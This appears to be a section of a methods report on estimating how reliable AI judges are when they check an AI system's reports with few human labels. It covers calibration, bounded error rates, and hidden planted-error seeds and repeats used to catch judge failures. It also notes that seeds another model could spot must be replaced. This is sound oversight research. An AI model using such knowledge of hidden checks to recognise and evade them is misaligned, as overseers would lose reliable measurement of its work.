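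### How many human labels a judge can save

With the best weight and a very large pile, using the judge's verdicts multiplies the number of checks needed for a given precision by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the example ρ² is 0.29, so 71 checks with the verdicts give the same precision as 100 without them.

Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that a judge no more accurate than the system under evaluation cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Suppose an AI system's reports are sound 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge helps most if its only mistakes are failing sound reports. Even then ρ² is only 0.44, so the institute still needs 56 checks instead of 100. As both accuracies approach 100%, the greatest possible saving approaches one half.

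This limit applies to the situation that overseers worry about most, in which the system is at least as capable as its judge.

### Bounded error rates

When labels are scarce, estimates of a judge's error rates can drift to implausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates and the system's failure rate together, but keeps each error rate within an interval that has a 75% probability of containing it, based on the labelled data. If the judge passed 54 of 60 sound reports and 16 of 40 flawed ones, the limits would be 84–93% for sensitivity and 32–49% for the false-pass rate.

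The limits make the estimate less variable but bias it if they exclude the true rates. In tests, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

These limits account only for sampling error in the labelled data, so an institute that relies on planted errors has to use its own judgement to widen them.

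### Calibrating a panel or pruning it

An institute with labelled reports could either drop its least accurate judges or keep them all and learn how much to trust each one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on four sets of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. It used half the labels to weight the judges and calibrate the panel's probabilities, and the other half to score the results.

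Pruning could improve the panel's raw accuracy, but after calibration the full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four sets. The difference was largest on RewardBench 2, where the average log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. The gain was small in absolute terms, since these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7% for the right answer.

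Li's weights show why a poor judge can help. A judge who is right on c of n labelled items gets the weight

ln[(c + 1) / (n − c + 1)]

A judge who is right on 35 of 50 items gets a weight of 0.81, and one who is right on only 15 gets −0.81. The negative weight reverses the second judge's verdicts, which then count as much toward the panel's decision as the first judge's.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses a different set of judges for each item by predicting which ones will agree with human experts. The chosen judges' combined scores correlated better with the experts' scores than those of fixed panels did. This method suits an institute that wants to reproduce expert ratings, but calibration is better suited to estimating how likely a verdict is to be right.

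### A procedure for the institute

The institute can combine these methods, but the evidence for the steps comes from separate studies, so the case for using them together is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

The pipeline's operator first sorts the claims in its 2,000 reports by why no correct answer is available. Suppose 1,200 of the reports depend on claims that another laboratory could check, and the other 800 on claims that nobody can check. For questions such as how important a finding is, the operator surveys experts about which answers are reasonable.

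It then picks 100 of the 1,200 reports at random and has them replicated. For the 800, the closest available seeds are the replicated reports on similar subjects and reports with planted errors. It hides the seeds in the judges' workload, along with 40 reports repeated in a different format. If a judge changes its verdict on eight of the 40, at least one verdict in each of those eight pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of its 80 verdicts on the repeated reports are wrong.

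Next, the institute fits a Dawid–Skene model to the panel's verdicts and compares its accuracy estimates with the replications. Suppose the model estimates that an AI judge is 95% accurate, but the judge was right on 78 of the 100 replicated reports. The 95% interval from the replications is 69% to 85%, so the institute should reject the model's estimate.

The institute can also use the replications to test whether judges make the same errors. Suppose 40 of the 100 reports turn out to be flawed, and two AI judges each pass 40% of the flawed reports. If their errors were independent, they would both pass about six of the 40. If they both pass 14, which would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, the institute should not treat their agreement as two separate opinions.

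Finally, the institute computes a range for the share of sound reports in each group. For the 1,200, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate of 60%, with a range of about 52% to 68%. For the 800, the institute has to assume limits on the judge's sensitivity and false-pass rate. If the judge passes 70% of these reports, and the assumed limits are 85% to 95% for sensitivity and 30% to 50% for the false-pass rate, then between 44% and 73% are sound. If the false-pass rate could be as high as 60%, the lower end falls to 29%. The institute should publish the two ranges separately, with the assumptions behind the second.

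| Step | Result that calls for action | Action | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the claims | Experts consider several answers reasonable | Measure opinion, not accuracy | Argument |
| Obtain seeds | Judges catch planted errors more often than natural ones | Retest with natural errors | Direct evidence from AI code reviewers |
| Hide the seeds | Another model can pick them out | Replace the seeds and retest | Analogy with airports and crime laboratories |
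| Hide repeats | A verdict changes | Escalate that report; retest the judge if this is common | Argument |
| Fit an agreement model | Its accuracy estimate falls outside the interval from replications | Rely on the replications | Direct evidence from labelled data sets |
| Test for shared errors | Judges err together more often than independence predicts | Add a different kind of judge; escalate important unanimous verdicts | Direct evidence from AI panels |
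| Compute bounds | The corrected share is below 0% or above 100% | Retest with new seeds | Argument (mathematical) |
| Report a range | The range includes the decision threshold | Check more reports or escalate the decision | Argument |

The institute can detect some problems with the correction without any new labels, because the corrected rate falls outside 0–100%. If the judge's pass rate on a later pile fell to 35%, for example, the corrected rate would be (0.35 − 0.40) / 0.50, or −10%. Unless sampling error could explain this, the judge's error rates must have changed since the test or never applied to that pile. The institute should also retest an AI judge whenever its developer updates the model or someone changes its instructions.
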